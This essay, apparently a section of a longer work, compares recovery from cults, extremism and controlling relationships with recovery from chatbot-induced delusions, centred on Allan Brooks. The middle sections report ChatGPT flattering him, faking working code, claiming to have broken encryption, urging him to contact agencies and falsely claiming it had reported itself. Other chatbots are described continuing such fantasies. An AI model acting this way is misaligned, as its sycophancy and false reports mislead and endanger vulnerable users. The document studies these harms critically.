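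In exit counseling, the family asks the member to talk voluntarily with a counselor, often for about three days, and the member may stop at any time. The counselor explains how the group recruits, brings documents that members have not seen, and usually introduces a former member. Practitioners have claimed that as many as 90 percent of those who stay for the whole visit then leave the group. But members who agree to spend three days hearing the case against their group probably have doubts already, and no independent researcher seems to have tested the method against a comparison group.

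### How former members feel

Margaret Singer ran discussion groups for about a hundred former cult members in the 1970s. Many were depressed, had trouble making decisions, or slipped into trance-like states, and she estimated that they took 6 to 18 months to recover. But about three quarters had not left entirely by their own choice, mostly because a court had given their parents temporary legal control over them. Everyone in the groups had also sought help.

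The sociologist Stuart Wright got very different results from 45 people who had left on their own. In 1984 he reported that two thirds considered themselves wiser for the experience and only 9 percent said they had been duped or brainwashed. In 1987 Bromley and the religion scholar James Lewis compared ways of leaving among 154 former members. Those who had left without counseling reported the fewest symptoms, such as nightmares and memory problems, and those who had been forcibly deprogrammed reported the most.

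Deprogramming may have caused some of this distress, and some deprogrammers told people to expect such symptoms. Alternatively, parents may have intervened in the worst cases. Nobody can separate these explanations without knowing how members felt before they left. Treatment studies are also hard to interpret. Clients of Wellspring, a residential center for former members in Ohio, were less depressed and anxious at the end of their stay than at the beginning, but people tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved without treatment.

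### Deradicalization programs

Governments and charities run programs, often in prisons, for people who belonged to violent movements. The psychologist John Horgan distinguishes deradicalization, giving up the beliefs, from disengagement, giving up only the violence. In 2017 Mary Beth Altier and colleagues reported on the autobiographies of 87 people who had been involved in terrorism. Disappointment with the group's leaders or strategy had driven them out more often than loss of faith in its ideology.

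Official success rates are hard to trust. Saudi Arabia has prisoners debate with clerics, then helps them with jobs, housing and even marriage. Its officials spoke of almost complete success until 2009, when the government's own list of 85 wanted suspects included 11 men who had been through the program after release from Guantanamo Bay. EXIT-Deutschland, which helps people leave the German far right, says that only about 3 percent of the more than 500 people it has helped went back, but those people had decided to leave before they contacted it. Relapse is also rare without such a program. Thomas Renard found that fewer than 5 percent of more than 500 people convicted of jihadist offenses in Belgium committed another.

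The best comparison comes from Sri Lanka, which detained thousands of Tamil Tigers after defeating them in 2009. In 2018 David Webber, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues reported that extremism scores fell over a year among detainees who received a full program of job training, counseling and education, but not among those who received very little. The detainees were not assigned to these groups at random, and all had reason to give answers that would please their captors. Their organization also no longer existed, so they could not rejoin it.

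### Controlling partners and lost relatives

A woman who leaves a controlling partner may have no doctrine to give up, but separation is often the most dangerous time, so advocates help her plan it in advance, including where to keep documents and which phone to use so he can't read her messages. Cris Sullivan and Deborah Bybee tested this kind of help by randomly assigning 278 women leaving a Michigan shelter to either ten weeks with a trained advocate, who helped with things like housing and legal aid, or no extra help. Over the next two years, 24 percent of the women with advocates suffered no further violence, compared with 11 percent of the others. A year after that, the difference in violence had faded, but the women who had had advocates still reported a better quality of life.

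Families of conspiracy believers have nothing comparable. By early 2021 well over 100,000 people had joined a Reddit forum for relatives and friends of QAnon followers, where many described a parent or spouse who would talk about nothing else. Counselors tend to advise relatives to stay in touch, avoid ridicule and ask questions, mainly because former believers say this helped them. Conversations with a language model have lowered conspiracy belief in experiments, but those participants had agreed to talk to it, and a believer who has stopped speaking to his family probably won't.

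### Allan Brooks

On May 6, 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto who had not finished high school, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT to explain it. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and the chatbot called this "incredibly insightful". Over the next two and a half weeks he came to believe that he had invented a mathematics in which numbers change over time.

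*Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a *New York Times* article republished by the Indian newspaper DT Next, draws on the full transcript, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, beginning on the first night, and each time it reassured him. When he pointed out his lack of schooling, it cited Leonardo da Vinci as someone else without a formal education. It also claimed to have used his theory to break the encryption that protects payments, but it was pretending that its programs worked.

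Because of the claim about encryption, Brooks felt he had to warn people. At the chatbot's urging, he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and dozens of specialists. Almost nobody answered. The chatbot told him this was because his findings were so serious, and that an agency was probably watching him. He skipped meals and looked for a black van outside.

The friends who saw Brooks's screenshots were enthusiastic, and one hoped for a share of the riches, but none of them could judge the mathematics. His older brother told him to snap out of it. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how Brooks reported this to ChatGPT, which argued that his brother was mistaken and offered to write a simpler version of the story for him.

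Brooks also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, which he used at work. The first time, he presented the theory as he saw it, and Gemini answered that if it held up he would be a genius of almost unprecedented ability. By May 24 the specialists' silence was bothering him. He realized his earlier questions had been leading, so he described the situation again as a neutral hypothetical. Gemini now put the odds that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he copied each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that none of it was true.

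The newspaper's reporters tested whether another chatbot would have protected him from the start. They gave Gemini and Claude excerpts from the middle of the conversation, each with fewer than 20 messages of context, and asked for the next reply. Both went along with the fantasy much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had helped Brooks because it received the whole story at once, without the weeks of agreement that led up to it, and because he had stopped asking for praise.

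ChatGPT's admission was not reliable either. It told Brooks that it had reported itself and that a person at OpenAI was reviewing his case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs, found that it had no way to report itself. It was still telling Brooks what he wanted to hear, though he now saw himself as a victim rather than a genius.

Brooks felt ashamed and had suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use mattered. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and the therapist he began seeing that July did not think he was psychotic. Both clinicians may have been right, since the psychiatrist was reading what he wrote in May and the therapist met him after it was over.

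### The Human Line

After posting about his experience on Reddit, Brooks met Étienne Brisson, a young Quebec businessman. One of Brisson's relatives had spent three weeks in a psychiatric hospital after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson had started the Human Line Project to collect such stories, and the two built a support group on the chat platform Discord. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* says the group had about 400 members in 2026, though only about 20 people attended its video meetings each week. Members are online day and night so that anyone tempted to go back to a chatbot can talk to a person instead.

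KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), an NPR report, describes how James, a member of a support group, stopped believing he had to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI. He had spent $900 on a computer for the rescue and was still working on it when he read the newspaper story about Brooks and recognized himself. He says the group, unlike a chatbot, disagrees with him and takes time to reply. The group includes both former believers and relatives, which causes friction. Some recent former believers still speak of their chatbots with reverence, which is painful for people like Dex, a moderator whose marriage ended after his wife began talking to spirits through ChatGPT.

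Members often compare getting out to leaving a cult. It differs in several ways:

- There is no group to flee. Brooks did not have to find a new home or lose friends who still believed. But he had no fellow members either, and so nobody with whom to compare doubts until he found the Human Line.
- There is no leader to discredit. The Democratic Workers Party collapsed when its members began to talk about Marlene Dixon. A chatbot has no secret life to expose, and Brooks's confessed everything without losing its place on his phone.
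- There is a complete record. Former sect members argue with their own memories, while Brooks could reread every message.
- The product is still in the user's pocket, and his employer may expect him to use it. Brooks and Brisson say that they have largely stopped using AI.

Some beliefs were also easier to test than others. Joe Alary, another Ontario man, believed for months that he was developing a theory of physics with his chatbot, and lost 60 pounds. Doctors prescribed mood stabilizers, but he refused them after the chatbot endorsed his doubts. He stopped believing when programmers he had hired opened his files and found nothing that worked. Programmers couldn't have tested a belief that the chatbot had a soul, and Brooks says that spiritual delusions are harder to disprove.

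Asking a second chatbot is an uncertain way out of a delusional spiral. 404 Media reported on a test in which Grok and Gemini did worst with simulated users who had delusions, while Claude and the newest GPT model did best and grew more careful as the conversations went on. Newer models may therefore interrupt some spirals, but the model that helped Brooks came from one of the two worst-performing families.

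### Relapse

Doctors have documented one relapse in detail. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) treated a 26-year-old medical professional who, after a night without sleep, came to believe she could reach her dead brother through GPT-4o. ChatGPT had told her, "You're not crazy." Her delusions cleared up in a week in hospital on antipsychotic medication. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulants, and she went back to long conversations with the chatbot. Three months later, after more poor sleep, the delusions returned, although this time the chatbot had hardly encouraged them. It is unclear from this case which of these changes mattered, but she said she understood the technology, and that was not enough to protect her.

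Nearly everything else known about recovery from chatbot delusions is testimony, mostly from people who found the Human Line and wanted to talk. Brooks and Brisson work for the group, and Brooks is suing OpenAI, so neither is neutral. Nobody seems to have published how many of the group's members relapse, or how they fare compared with people who stopped on their own. People who stop believing may still miss the belief. Brisson says his uncle now knows that the AI companion was never sentient, but still seems to wish it had been.
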